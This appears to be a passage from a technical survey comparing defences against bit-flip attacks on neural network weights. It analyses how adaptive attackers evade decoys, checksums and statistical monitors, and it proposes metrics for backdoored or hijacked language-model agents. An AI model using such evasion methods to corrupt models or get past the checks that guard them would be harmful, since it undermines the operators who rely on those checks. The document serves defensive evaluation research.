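The defender stores QᵀW instead of W and rotates the incoming values while the model runs. The output stays the same apart from rounding. In two dimensions, the rotation turns (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). Over 64 channels, a value of 6 becomes 6/√64 = 0.75 in each, ignoring signs. If a flip changes a stored weight by Δ, that value contributes 0.75Δ to the error instead of 6Δ. The other rotated values also contribute to each channel, so the total error can be larger.

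The rotation takes almost the opposite approach to *NeuroPots*, which enlarges some activations to attract the attacker. It leaves fewer weak points to find, but it doesn't detect or repair flips.

Liu and Chen measured four outcomes:

- **Flips until perplexity exceeds 100.** The eight undefended models needed between 2 and 18 flips under progressive bit search. With the defence, OPT-125M needed 79 and Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 99, while the other six stayed below the limit for all 100 flips. On five of those six, an existing rotation designed for compressing models did about as well.
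- **Damage from random faults.** In the trials where *RADAR* always failed, the rotated models never did. Their perplexity stayed below 16.
- **The cost of recreating a known failure.** The researchers took three single flips that each ruined an undefended model and calculated how many it would take to cause the same error in the rotated one. The answers ranged from 1,906 to 12,197.
- **Accuracy after 100 flips.** Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% on four subjects from MMLU, 72% on a test of common sense and 84% on one about everyday physics, all close to its normal results. The last two tests had only 100 questions each, so those scores could be off by 7 to 10 points.

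The first outcome measures the flips needed, and the second and fourth measure how well the defence limits damage. A perplexity of 100 is a lenient limit, because Llama-2-7B normally scores about 5 and would be badly damaged long before reaching 100. But the paper also reports the actual perplexity values, and Llama-2-7B was still at 5.3 after 100 flips.

Liu and Chen warn that the number of bit flips needed to recreate a failure isn't a minimum for all attacks. An attacker who wants to damage the model doesn't have to recreate one particular error. For the rotated OPT-125M, recreating the failure required 1,906 flips, but progressive bit search pushed the same model past a perplexity of 100 with only 79.

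None of the four outcomes measures whether the defence stops a backdoor, a false answer chosen by the attacker or a hijacked agent. Liu and Chen mention single-flip backdoors and attacks on agents as reasons for concern, but didn't test either. The rotation might weaken these attacks, since each flip has less effect. But a model can keep its normal perplexity and accuracy while still responding to a trigger, so the published results don't show whether the rotation weakens them.

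The tests also allowed flips only in the 8-bit weights of the model's linear layers. They excluded word embeddings, normalisation parameters, scale factors and the defence's own data. CoarseHammer targets numbers stored outside the 8-bit weights, so these results don't show that the defence would withstand it.

### Better measures for targeted attacks, backdoors and language models

For an attack on one class, researchers should report three results after the defence has acted: what share of that class's images get the attacker's label, what share get the right label, and how accurate the model is on the other classes. If an attack makes a model label hens as geese, and the repaired model labels them as ducks, the attack has failed but the model still can't recognise hens. ImageNet's 50 validation images per class are rather few for measuring the first two results, because each image changes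 them by 2 percentage points.

If the attacker targeted a single image, evaluators should check whether the defence restores that image's original label, and repeat the attack for many different images. With a randomised defence such as *Aegis*, they should also submit each image several times.

The main measure for a backdoor is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label after the defence acts. The test should exclude images that already belong to the target class, since on a ten-class set these would give even a clean model an attack success rate of about 10%. It should also apply the trigger to the clean model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the trigger covered nearly 10% of the image and was designed to activate particular units, so it might cause some errors even without flipped bits.

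Language models need measures that match the attacker's goal:

| Attacker's goal | What to measure after the defence has acted |
|---|---|
| General collapse | Accuracy on several tasks, as well as perplexity |
| False answers to chosen questions | How often the model gives the attacker's answer and how often the right one, including when the questions are reworded |
| Harmful content | The share of harmful requests that the model fulfils |
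| Endless generation | The length of replies to a fixed set of prompts, and the share that reach the limit |
| Hijacked agent | The share of triggered tasks in which the agent takes the attacker's chosen action, including tool calls that don't affect its final answer |

Researchers should apply the same measure to the clean, attacked and repaired models. The share of the harm undone is then

(attacked − repaired) / (attacked − clean).

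Suppose a shopping agent recommends the attacker's vendor in 3% of triggered tasks before the attack, 95% after it and 40% after repair. The repair has removed 55 of the 92 percentage points the attack added, or about 60% of the harm. The same formula works for accuracy. *RADAR* with small groups undid 95% of the damage from ten bit flips in ResNet-18, though the repaired network would narrowly fail the 3-point test.

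## How the three rates come apart on the same attacks

Liu and colleagues measured detection and mitigation on the same attacked models, so their results show how far the two rates can differ. Their basic attackers, who don't know a defence is present, used progressive bit search, the targeted attack T-BFA, or DeepHammer. Each attack produced 50 attack chains on each of six networks with one-shot decoys, for a total of 900 attacked models.

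| Network | Detection, all three attacks | Mitigation, progressive bit search | Mitigation, T-BFA | Mitigation, DeepHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 100% | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| WideResNet-28 | 100% | 86% | 86% | 82% |
| Average | 100% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% |

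The defence flagged all 900 models and repaired 797 of them to within 3 percentage points of the original accuracy. In the other 103 cases, an operator would have received an alarm but still had a model that failed the test. The T-BFA column is the least reliable, because a well-targeted attack barely changes overall accuracy.

DeepHammer left the most models unrepaired. It flips only one bit per memory page, so its flips are more scattered, and Liu and colleagues say that fewer of them land in decoys.

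MobileNet-V2 and WideResNet-28 had the lowest mitigation rates against every attack, and attackers needed the fewest flips on them, three or four on average. When three flips do all the damage, a single flip outside the decoys can leave the model badly impaired. MobileNet-V2 also had the smallest allowance for damage, because it had already lost 1.93 points to its decoys. Six networks are too few to separate these explanations.

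The table has no trapping rates, but Liu and colleagues report all three rates in their experiment with memory page sizes. Against DeepHammer, with ordinary 4 KB pages, the average trapping rate was 72.3%, the mitigation success rate was 92% and the detection rate was 100%.

### A simple model of the gap

Suppose an attack makes k flips, and each lands in a decoy with probability t, wherever the others land. Suppose also that the checksums notice every flip in a decoy. The attack then escapes detection only if all k flips miss the decoys, so

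probability of detection = 1 − (1 − t)^k
probability that every flip lands in a decoy = t^k.

The average trapping rate is t, however many flips there are. With t = 72.3%, the other two probabilities quickly move apart:

| Flips (k) | Attack detected | Every flip in a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 92.3% | 52.3% |
| 3 | 97.9% | 37.8% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 19.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 3.9% |
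| 22 | almost 100% | 0.08% |

DeepHammer needed an average of five flips to ruin the ResNet-20 that had decoys. For a five-flip attack, the predicted detection rate is 99.8%, but the predicted chance that the golden copy can undo the whole attack is only 20%, because detection requires just one flip to land in a decoy and a complete repair requires all five to do so.

A detection rate of 100% is therefore weak evidence of good trapping. With ten flips per attack and a trapping rate of 40%, the defence would detect 99.4% of attacks, and it would detect all 50 attacks in a 50-attack test about three times in four. Kummer and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiments on graph networks, where the trapping rate averaged 46% but detection rates were at least 99%.

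Liu and colleagues don't name the network in the page-size experiment, so five flips is only an illustration. It was more likely VGG-16, on which DeepHammer needed about 22 flips. The mitigation rate of 92% matches the VGG-16 result in the main experiment, whereas ResNet-20 had 90%. The spread of the trapping rates also fits. If flips are independent, the standard deviation between attacks should be

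√(t(1 − t)/k),

or about 20 percentage points for five flips and 9.5 for 22. The reported figure is 8.5. With 22 flips, fewer than one attack in a thousand would land entirely in decoys, yet the defence still repaired 92% of the models.

### When flips aren't independent

Real flips depend on each other, because the search chooses each one after applying the earlier ones. The same average trapping rate can therefore occur with quite different detection rates.

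Suppose the first of five flips always lands in a decoy and each later flip has a 65.4% chance of landing in one. The average trapping rate is still 72.3%, but the defence now detects every attack. The chance that all five flips land in decoys falls slightly, to 18%.

Suppose instead that 72.3% of attacks put every flip in decoys and the rest put none there. The trapping rate is unchanged, but the detection rate is only 72.3%, and more flips don't raise it. A skilled attacker would try to cause this by finding a whole attack chain that avoids the decoys.

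One relation holds with or without independence. If the trapping rate is the average of the rates for individual attacks, then

share of attacks entirely in decoys ≤ trapping rate ≤ share of attacks with at least one flip in a decoy.

If a defence that checks only its decoys has a detection rate below its trapping rate, its checksums must be missing some of the trapped flips.

The three VGG-16 attacks described earlier give some evidence that early flips land in decoys more often than later ones. The first three flips of each attack all landed in decoys, as did 22 of the 29 flips overall. If those 22 had been spread randomly through the order of flips, the chance that they would include all nine early flips would be about one in 20. The attacks also share several weights, so they are weaker evidence than three independent attacks would be.

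The results for MobileNet-V2 are harder to explain. Its decoys were only 1.1 times as active as before, and their backup took up 0.1% of the network's storage. But the defence detected all 150 attacks on it, even though each needed only about three flips. If flips were independent, the trapping rate would probably have to be at least 73% to produce that result. Either these weak decoys attracted about as many flips as the stronger ones elsewhere, or nearly every attack began with a decoy. The trapping rate for this network would help settle the question, but Liu and colleagues don't report it.

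The model also assumes that the checksums never fail. *NeuroPots* adds up the decoy weights in each filter by giving the layer an artificial input, with 1s in the decoy's feature map and 0s everywhere else. The first output value is then the sum, so the check needs no special hardware. A plain sum misses two equal and opposite changes in the same filter. But a typical filter holds only nine decoy weights, so an ordinary attack would rarely escape detection by accidentally making such a pair and flipping no bits in other decoy weights.

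### Why a repair can succeed without every flip

The mitigation success rate is far higher than the chance of trapping every flip, so many repaired networks must still contain corrupted weights. The model gives a rough estimate of how many corrupted weights remain. Suppose an attack makes five flips and the repaired network passes the 3-point test if few enough of them remain. The success rate would be 58% if the network could tolerate one remaining flip, 87% if it could tolerate two, and 98% if it could tolerate three. The measured rate of 92% lies between the last two. For attacks of 22 flips, the network would have to tolerate eight or nine remaining flips.

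Accuracy after a defence has restored some weights probably depends more on which flips remain than on how many. In an invented example, an attack makes five flips, and the fourth lowers accuracy by 15 points because the first three have already distorted the values that reach it. On a clean network, the same flip would lower accuracy by half a point. If the other four flips are in decoys, the defence restores those weights and the fourth flip loses most of its effect.

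The three VGG-16 attacks fit this explanation, since all the repaired models passed the 3-point test even though only one attack had landed entirely in decoys. A more direct test, which Liu and colleagues don't report, would restore only the first three flips of each attack, then only the last three, and compare the accuracy.

### Attacks with a single flip

For an attack with one flip, the detection rate falls to the trapping rate, t, because the defence detects and repairs the flip if it lands in a decoy and otherwise does neither. At a trapping rate of 72.3%, more than a quarter of such attacks would go unnoticed.

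Single-flip attacks exist, including backdoors in floating-point classifiers and flips that make language models collapse. Liu and colleagues tested only 8-bit networks, on which attackers usually needed several flips, so their 100% detection rate can't be assumed to apply to single-flip attacks. The real rate for those attacks might be higher than 72.3% if the search usually starts with a decoy, or lower if the attacker has a different goal.

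*LM-Fix*, the defence for language models that compares the output for a fixed test input with a stored copy, shows the same pattern without decoys. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that it detects more than 94% of single flips and nearly 100% of attacks with several flips. This is consistent with a simple calculation: if each flip has an independent 94% chance of changing the test output, the defence should detect 99.6% of attacks with two flips.

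Repair is a separate step in *LM-Fix*, and more flips make it harder:

1. The program clears the system's cache, in case the fault is there, and repeats the test.
2. If the fault persists, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layers.
3. Within a damaged layer, it finds which columns of the weight table give wrong results, then turns the table by 90 degrees and does the same for the rows. The suspect weights are where these rows and columns cross.
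4. It calculates the original weights from results that it stored when the model was clean.

The last step is ordinary algebra. Suppose two weights, a and b, are corrupt, and the stored results show that 2a + 3b was 19 and a + b was 8. The only solution is a = 5 and b = 3. The program treats the stored bits of each weight as an integer, so rounding can't affect the answer.

Each unknown weight requires another equation, and therefore more stored data. Tahmasivand and colleagues store enough to recover up to 50 weights per layer, which takes 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. An attack that changed 60 weights in one layer would almost certainly set off the alarm, but it would exceed this limit, and the operator might have to reload the model. The researchers report that their repair is more than 100 times faster than a full reload, so even with perfect detection, failing to repair the model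 could make recovery much slower.

### What BitShield's 97.51% counts

In *BITSHIELD*, Chen and colleagues use "detection" and "mitigation" interchangeably. They reason that Rowhammer attackers usually want to stay hidden, so exposing an attack defeats its purpose. Their main result is an average mitigation rate of 97.51%, the share of attempted attacks that did not succeed.

Three simulated attackers each made 50 attempts on each of ten networks and five grades of memory, or 7,500 attempts in total. Two of the attackers flipped bits in the program's code, and one flipped bits in the weights. All three knew how the defence worked. This is how the attempts ended:

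| Outcome | Attacks on code | Attacks on weights | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker found no usable flips | 2,346 | 88 | 32.5% |
| Statistical check raised an alarm | 1,254 | 2,225 | 46.4% |
| Code checksum stopped the program | 1,257 | 0 | 16.8% |
| Flips did too little damage | 143 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0 | 187 | 2.5% |

The first four outcomes all count as mitigation, but only the middle two, which make up 63.1% of attempts, involve detecting an attack while the program runs.

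In nearly a third of attempts, the attacker searched for flips that would do enough damage without setting off the defence, found none, and never attacked. The defence probably caused these failures for attacks on code, because every such attack succeeded on the unprotected networks. For attacks on weights, about 94 of the 2,500 attempts failed even on unprotected networks, roughly as many as the 88 that failed at this stage with the defence in place, so the defence probably wasn't the cause.

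The detection rate also depends on which attempts count as attacks. Attackers went ahead with flips in 5,066 attempts, and the defence detected 4,736 of them, or 93.5%. The same experiment can therefore yield a rate of 63.1% if researchers count detections among all attempts, 93.5% if they count detections among attacks that went ahead, or 97.5% if they count all failed attempts.

None of these rates measures repair. *BITSHIELD* doesn't restore weights or code. After an alarm from the statistical check, the model stays corrupted until the operator reloads it, and a checksum mismatch crashes the program. *NeuroPots* counts an attack as mitigated only if accuracy recovers, so by its definition none of the 4,736 detected attacks would count until someone reloaded a clean copy.

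The average also combines very different success rates. Attacks on code made up two-thirds of the attempts, and none succeeded. Attacks on weights succeeded 7.48% of the time, ranging from 1.2% on two networks to 24.8% on a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10.

However, counting those 187 successful attacks as complete failures of the defence slightly understates its effect. Protected networks kept an average accuracy of 54% after a successful attack, compared with 11% for unprotected ones. The attacker had to avoid flips that would set off the alarm, and the remaining flips did less damage.

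### A 100% that probably measures detection

Chen and colleagues also compare *BITSHIELD* with three earlier defences against attackers who flip weight bits and try to evade the defence. These are *Aegis*, which lets inputs leave the network early; *NeuroPots*; and an older method that hides a fingerprint in the weights. The last column below is an inference about what each mitigation rate counts.

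| Defence | Slowdown | Accuracy loss | Mitigation rate | What the rate probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aegis* | none | 1.24% | 63.76% | Inputs on which the attack failed |
| Fingerprinting | 7.20% | at most 0.09% | 90.00% | A calculated limit on the attacker's success |
| *NeuroPots* | 3.93% | 1.38% | 100.00% | Attacked models that the defence flagged |
| *BITSHIELD* | 2.47% | none | 92.52% | Attempts on weights that did not succeed |

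The *NeuroPots* row appears to come from that paper's own tables rather than a new experiment. The average slowdown of the paper's six networks is 3.93%, and the average accuracy loss with one-shot decoys is 1.38% if each loss is measured as a percentage of the network's original accuracy. Both averages match the row to two decimal places.

If the first two figures come from the *NeuroPots* paper, the 100% probably does too. That paper reports a detection rate of 100% for every network and attack, but mitigation averages 78.5% against attackers who adapt to the defence. Chen and colleagues treat "detection" and "mitigation" as equivalent, so they may have entered the detection rate under "mitigation", an error that would favour a rival defence over their own. They could also have run *NeuroPots* themselves and measured 100%, but they don't describe such a test.

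The *Aegis* row supports this reading. The defence's published results include 24 attack success rates for attackers who knew about it, which average 36.24%. Subtracting this average from 100% gives exactly 63.76%. But those success rates are shares of inputs, not of attacked models. The 90% for fingerprinting may come from a setting that its designers chose so that an attacker who overwrote more than 4% of the memory blocks would succeed at most 10% of the time. That attacker changes far more of the model than one who flips a few bits.

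The accuracy losses don't seem to use the same unit either. The figure for *Aegis* matches its average loss in percentage points, while the figure for *NeuroPots* matches a loss relative to the original accuracy. *NeuroPots* lowered accuracy by 0.97 percentage points, less than *Aegis* did, although the table lists a larger loss for *NeuroPots*.

Replacing 100% with 78.5% would not make the table a fair ranking, because it would compare a repair rate for *NeuroPots* with a rate for *BITSHIELD* that involves no repair. The attackers' goals also differ. Most attackers in *NeuroPots* had to reduce the network to random guessing, while a loss of 3 points was enough in *BITSHIELD*.

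### Detection and repair in one table

Researchers could avoid much of this confusion if they sorted attacked models by whether the defence detected the attack and whether it undid or prevented the harm. Against basic attackers, *NeuroPots* detected the attack and repaired the model in 797 cases, detected it without repairing the model in 103, and missed none. *BITSHIELD* detected 4,736 attacks without repairing the model, and missed 143 that did little harm and 187 that succeeded. The 2,434 attempts in which the attacker found no usable flips belong in a separate count because they corrupted no model.

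Trapping rate does not belong in this table because it describes where the flips landed. The examples below include a defence that prevents harm without raising an alarm.

| | Harm undone or prevented | Harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack detected** | All six flips of an attack on VGG-16 land in *NeuroPots* decoys. The checksums reveal them, and the golden copy restores the accuracy that the network had before the attack. | *BITSHIELD* finds that the program's code has changed and crashes the program. Users get no wrong answers, but they have no service until the operator reloads a clean copy. |
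| **Attack not detected** | An attacker corrupts the final layer of a network with *Aegis*. An image leaves through an earlier exit and gets the right label, and the operator never learns of the attack. | An attacker flips weight bits that keep *BITSHIELD*'s statistical check within its normal range. Accuracy falls by more than 3 points, and the model stays in use. |

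## Attackers who know about the defence

Most of the *NeuroPots* results so far come from tests with attackers who did not know that the network contained decoys. But the design is public, so a real attacker may know about it and change the attack accordingly. Researchers call such an attacker adaptive. Adaptive attackers vary widely in strength, so a claim that a defence withstands them means little without details of what they knew and what they tried.

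### Basic, expert and oracle attackers

Liu and colleagues define three levels of knowledge:

- A **basic attacker** doesn't know that a defence is present and runs the standard attack.
- An **expert attacker** knows the principles. For *NeuroPots*, that means knowing that the defender picks units at random, makes them more active and checks their weights, but not which units or how many.
- An **oracle attacker** knows every detail, including the position of each decoy.

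All three have a complete copy of the network as deployed, decoys included. None of them can reach the checksums or the golden copy.

Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024), in *Forget and Rewire*, use the same three names for attacks on transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They distinguish the attackers by whether they know about the defence, know how the defender configured it, can compute gradients on the deployed model, and need an equivalent model for testing. Access to gradients matters a great deal because it lets an attacker rerun the whole search on the protected network. Without it, the attacker has to work from the original network and hope that the same bits still matter in the protected one.

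### Secrets that the defender can replace

Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows a system's design and rely only on the key staying secret, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. They do this because a design is much harder to replace than a key, which a defender can regenerate in moments if they suspect a leak, and because anyone can read a design once it is published.

Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, apply this rule to weight-fault attacks. Their defence adds dummy units and program instructions that only shift everything after them to new memory addresses. The attacker may know how this works, but not how many dummies there are or where they are. An attack chain prepared for the original layout then hits more or less random bits, which usually does little harm.

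A replaceable secret is useful only if the attacker can't work it out from what they can already see. The decoy positions in *NeuroPots* may not meet this condition. The one-shot method changes only the decoys, so if the defender started from a public model, an attacker could find every decoy by comparing the deployed weights with the public ones. None of the expert attackers in the paper tries this. Retraining should hide the decoys better because it changes weights throughout the network.

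The defender also has to replace the secret before the attacker can use it. Yan and colleagues suggest changing the layout about every ten minutes, and argue that this is safe because Rowhammer can take hours. But much of that time is preparation, and DeepHammer needs only 66 seconds. Ten minutes is therefore short enough only if the attacker can't quickly learn the new layout. Yan and colleagues give some evidence that attackers can't in a 2026 version of *ObfusBFA*, where they report that an attack meant to extract the model by observing the hardware recovered bit locations with only 0.7% accuracy.

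### How expert attackers avoid the decoys

The expert attackers in *NeuroPots* all use DeepHammer, with its limit of one flip per memory page, but each restricts the search differently:

- **Avoiding sensitive weights.** The attacker skips the 2% of weights with the largest gradients in each layer, because decoys are supposed to have large gradients.
- **Avoiding active units.** The attacker skips every weight that leaves the most active 5% of units.
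- **Attacking only active units.** This attacker does the opposite and flips bits only in the top 5%, betting that the defender has kept the decoys out of the highest ranks to hide them.
- **Avoiding often-hit units.** The attacker runs the search 50 times with different example inputs, notes which units attract more than two flips, and leaves those units out of the real attack.

Liu and colleagues ran each attack 50 times on each of six networks. The defence detected all 1,200 attacks but repaired only 942 of the models, or 78.5%. The table compares these attackers with the basic one. The lowest rate is the repair rate for the network on which repair worked least often.

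| Attacker | Average mitigation | Lowest mitigation | Flips on ResNet-20 | Flips on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic DeepHammer | 85.3% | 78% | 5 | 22 |
| Avoids sensitive weights | 76.3% | 64% | 17 | 75 |
| Avoids active units | 74.7% | 68% | 20 | 80 |
| Attacks only active units | 82.3% | 76% | 17 | 62 |
| Avoids often-hit units | 80.7% | 74% | 19 | 60 |

On the protected ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the expert attackers needed roughly three to four times as many flips as the basic attacker. However, decoys make a network easier to ruin, so the fairer comparison is with an unprotected network. Basic DeepHammer needed 16 flips on an unprotected ResNet-20 and 41 on an unprotected VGG-16. Compared with those figures, the experts needed at most four more flips (25%) on the protected ResNet-20 and 50% to 100% more on the protected VGG-16. On MobileNet-V2, every attack took about three flips with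 or without decoys.

The perfect detection rate is again weak evidence of good trapping, because avoiding decoys makes an attack longer, which gives the defence more chances to detect it. If each flip independently has only a 5% chance of being trapped, the defence will still detect 98.3% of 80-flip attacks.

That doesn't explain MobileNet-V2, where the defence detected all 200 expert attacks although each made only about three flips. The basic attacks raised the same question, but most of the expert attackers were also trying to avoid the decoys. Perhaps the avoidance rules worked badly on this model because its weak decoys didn't rank high enough to be skipped, but that wouldn't explain why the decoys attracted so many flips.

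The attacker who avoids often-hit units could also be more persistent. The simulated attacker ran only one round of up to 100 trial searches and identified a small share of the decoys, probably because the searches kept landing on the same few. An attacker who repeatedly excluded the decoys already found and searched again would probably find more each round.

### Can a threshold bypass the decoys?

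Nazari and colleagues say that an expert attacker can bypass *NeuroPots* by setting a threshold. They make this criticism in one line of their conference slides, without testing it or suggesting a value for the threshold. They presumably mean that the attacker would ignore any weight or unit above some level of sensitivity or activity.

Liu and colleagues had already tested thresholds of this kind on VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-34. When the attacker skipped the top 10% of weights by gradient instead of the top 2%, the defence still detected every attack and repaired only slightly fewer models. The attacks also needed about 14 times the baseline number of flips on AlexNet and ResNet-34, and on VGG-16 the attacker reached the 500-flip limit before succeeding. The VGG-16 figure shows that the baseline was the unprotected network, so these attacks needed far more flips than attacks on a network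 with no defence.

A threshold on activity weakened the defence more. When the attacker skipped the most active 30% of units, the mitigation success rate fell by about 20%, while the number of flips rose at least tenfold.

These results count against the criticism if "bypass" means escaping detection, but partly support it if "bypass" means leaving damage that the defence can't repair. Even then, they support it only for an attacker who can make well over a hundred flips. Detecting an attack that long is weak evidence that the decoys are attractive, because they take up about 0.35% of VGG-16 and 500 flips scattered at random would hit at least one of them about 83% of the time.

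The tests also leave out transformers, which Nazari and colleagues study. Liu and Chen's *Rotated Robustness* examines a small language model in which one channel was about 30 times as active as its neighbours. An ordinary unit would still be far less active than that channel if its activity were tripled, so natural weak points might attract more flips than the decoys even without a threshold.

### The oracle test measures something else

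An oracle attacker can avoid every decoy, so all three rates are known before the test begins. The trapping rate is zero. The detection rate is also zero because the checksums cover only decoys, and nothing triggers a repair. Liu and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't consider recovery here because the attacker bypasses the defence completely.

They instead measure how many flips the oracle needs, and they do so on a different defence, a hybrid that works as follows:

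1. Rank the layers by how sensitive their weights are.
2. Turn every unit in the most sensitive layers into a decoy.
3. In moderately sensitive layers, make decoys of the most active units, for example the top 10%. Halve the activation of many of the remaining active units and double their outgoing weights, so that a bit flip there does half as much damage. Liu and colleagues call these enhanced neurons.
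4. Leave the least sensitive layers alone.

The simulated oracle avoids both the decoys and the enhanced neurons, and must reduce the network to random guessing with the weights that remain.

| Network | Flips without a defence | Flips with the hybrid | Share of weights in decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 14 | 82 to 243 | 1.8% to 2.4% |
| VGG-16 | 41 | over 500 | 0.15% |
| AlexNet | 15 | 181 | 1.06% |
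| ResNet-34 | 10 | 130 | 0.42% |

The range for ResNet-20 comes from making between 5% and 20% of the units in the moderately sensitive layers into decoys.

Counting flips is a reasonable way to measure this hybrid, since it can only make an oracle's attack longer. But the change of measure obscures the fact that the original defence, which detected every expert attack, would detect none from an oracle. The paper's results tables leave this out, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many flips an oracle would need against the original version. The number would probably be close to that for an unprotected network, because avoiding 20 of ResNet-20's roughly 700 units still leaves plenty of good targets.

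The simulated oracle may also have been weaker than a real one. Liu and colleagues describe enhanced neurons as less sensitive but don't mention checksums on these neurons' weights. If nothing guards those weights, an oracle has no reason to avoid them. Two flips in enhanced neurons might do as much damage as one in an ordinary sensitive unit, so attacking them could take far fewer flips than the 82 needed in the least sensitive parts of the network.

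ResNet-20 has about 278,000 8-bit weights, which fit in about 68 memory pages of 4 KB. If DeepHammer can flip only one bit per page, it cannot make even 82 flips. Either Liu and colleagues relaxed that limit for the ResNet-20 test, or an attacker bound by it could not have completed the attack. If the limit applies, the network's accuracy after 68 flips would be a more useful measure.

### Avoiding the detector or the protected bits

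The attackers in *BITSHIELD* know the program, the weights, the defence and which memory cells will flip, so they would count as oracles in Liu and colleagues' terms. Chen and colleagues made their weight attacker avoid changing the weights that most affect G, the number that the statistical check monitors. Whenever a trial attack set off the alarm, the attacker avoided a larger share of the weights, up to a fixed maximum.

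With a low maximum, almost no attacks succeeded. With a maximum of 90%, the highest tested, the average success rate was 15.29%, about twice the 7.48% in the paper's main results for weight attacks. An attacker who knew the defence fully would choose the most effective setting, so about 85% is a fairer mitigation rate for these attacks than the main figure of 92.52%. Accuracy after successful attacks averaged about 53% and hardly varied with the setting.

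Even this attacker didn't use everything it knew. It avoided weights based on their individual effects on G, but only the final value of G matters. Suppose the normal range is 105 to 430 and one flip raises G from 324 to 450. That flip alone would set off the alarm, but a second flip that lowers G by 60 would bring it back into range. A better attack would look for sets of flips that do the most damage while keeping G within its range. Carlini's attack on the trapdoor defence worked in a similar way. Chen and colleagues also kept the default settings of the 2019 bit search, including a maximum of 20 rounds, rather than tuning them for *BITSHIELD*.

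Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) take a simpler approach in *DNN-Defender*, which protects a priority list of sensitive bits by swapping data around inside the memory. Their adaptive attacker knows the list and searches only the other bits. This test suits a defence that covers only part of a model, and resembles the *NeuroPots* oracle. The result depends on how sensitive the best unprotected bits are, so a longer list should help. The test doesn't show whether an attacker could interfere with the swapping itself.

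### Attacks on a random layout

The adaptive attacker in *ObfusBFA* knows the defence's design and has the original model, but not the protected one. Yan and colleagues argue that this attacker's only option is to flip more bits, so they let the attacker flip every bit within a distance x of each original target, with x between 3 and 11.

The results are weaker than the paper's description of them as highly robust suggests. For each network, the table shows accuracy under the most damaging of the five distances. The last column is calculated from the other two.

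| Network | Original accuracy | Lowest accuracy under adaptive attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 85.36% | 76.11% | 9.25 |
| ResNet-32 | 84.38% | 75.05% | 9.33 |
| ResNet-34 | 85.70% | 81.73% | 3.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.84% | 74.36% | 1.48 |
| VGG-16 | 84.26% | 80.21% | 4.05 |

These networks remain usable, and without the defence a basic attack reduced the accuracy of all five to below 20%. But under the 3-point test that both *NeuroPots* and *BITSHIELD* use, the attacker would succeed on four of the five. Yan and colleagues give *ObfusBFA* a mitigation rate of 100% in their comparison with other defences.

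The attacker also searches in the wrong places. If each filter in a layer holds 144 weights, one dummy filter moves everything behind it by 144 places, so searching 11 places either side of the old address cannot find the target. The extra flips are effectively random. A stronger attacker would try the shifts that dummy filters cause, or find a way to observe the new layout.

Yan and colleagues came closer to this in their tests on program code. Compilers usually place blocks of code at multiples of 16 bytes, so the attacker also tried addresses one and two blocks further on. Accuracy never fell, but more programs crashed or timed out, which would be enough for an attacker who wanted an outage.

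Adapting made the attacker less successful in some of the targeted attacks. The basic version of T-BFA, which makes the network misclassify one class as another, worked on 21.4% of inputs for the protected ResNet-32, while the adaptive version worked on only 1.83%. On ResNet-34 the adaptive version did better, at 22.9% compared with 10.43%. A sensible attacker would use whichever version works better, so the relevant result for each network is the higher of the two.

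### Random choices during inference

An attacker who knows about *Aegis* can't predict which exits it will randomly choose, but can look for bit flips that work whichever exits it picks, for example in early layers that many exits share. In its designers' tests, knowing about the defence raised the average success rate from about 16% to 36%, compared with 83% on undefended networks.

Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, combine randomness with a secret key. Their defence, PARDEF, protects a stored model file from tampering before the program loads it, so it doesn't cover flips in a model that is already running. It has three parts:

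1. A secret key determines how the defender shuffles and rescales the network's channels. The outputs stay the same.
2. The defender stores the weights in an error-correcting code. When the program loads the model, it repairs small errors and refuses to load a file with larger ones that it can detect.
3. During inference, the program adds slight random noise to the weights and averages five runs. If the two most likely classes are close together, it does 25 runs and takes a vote.

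The attacker has the protected weights and the inference code but not the key. The attacker estimates the effect of each change under many random samples of the noise and averages the results, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Averaging helps because a bit can look important under one sample by chance, while changing a bit that scores highly on average should do damage in most runs.

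Duan and colleagues tried this with three attacks. ProFlip flips 50 chosen bits, P3A alters whole channels, and APA makes small changes to a large share of the weights. The attackers first adapted to individual parts of the defence, for example by concentrating bit flips in a few code blocks so that the damage couldn't be repaired. They then combined these methods to attack all three parts together. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after each attack, averaged over two networks and three datasets.

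| Attack | No defence | Adapted to particular parts | Adapted to the whole defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFlip | 78% | 38% | 46% |
| P3A | 89% | 54% | 63% |
| APA | 35% | 11% | 17% |

With the same budget, attacking the whole defence rather than particular parts of it raised each of the 18 success rates by 4 to 11 percentage points. An evaluation that used only the attacks on parts would therefore have overstated the protection. PARDEF still helps, but the strongest attack succeeds on nearly two-thirds of the images.

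Shuffling may also add less protection than it seems to. Duan and colleagues note that 64 channels can be arranged in more than 10^89 ways, but an attacker with the protected weights doesn't need to recover the original order. If three channels have sensitivities of 1, 9 and 2, shuffling them might give 9, 2 and 1. The attacker can compute the sensitivities on the shuffled copy and still find the channel with a sensitivity of 9, because shuffling alone doesn't change the sensitivities, though rescaling could.

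Removing the shuffling and rescaling raised P3A's success rate on one ResNet-32 from 18.4% to 67.6%. When the attacker adapted to the whole defence, P3A reached 60.5% on the same network with the shuffling in place. If the budgets were the same, the adaptive attacker overcame most of the protection that the key was supposed to provide.

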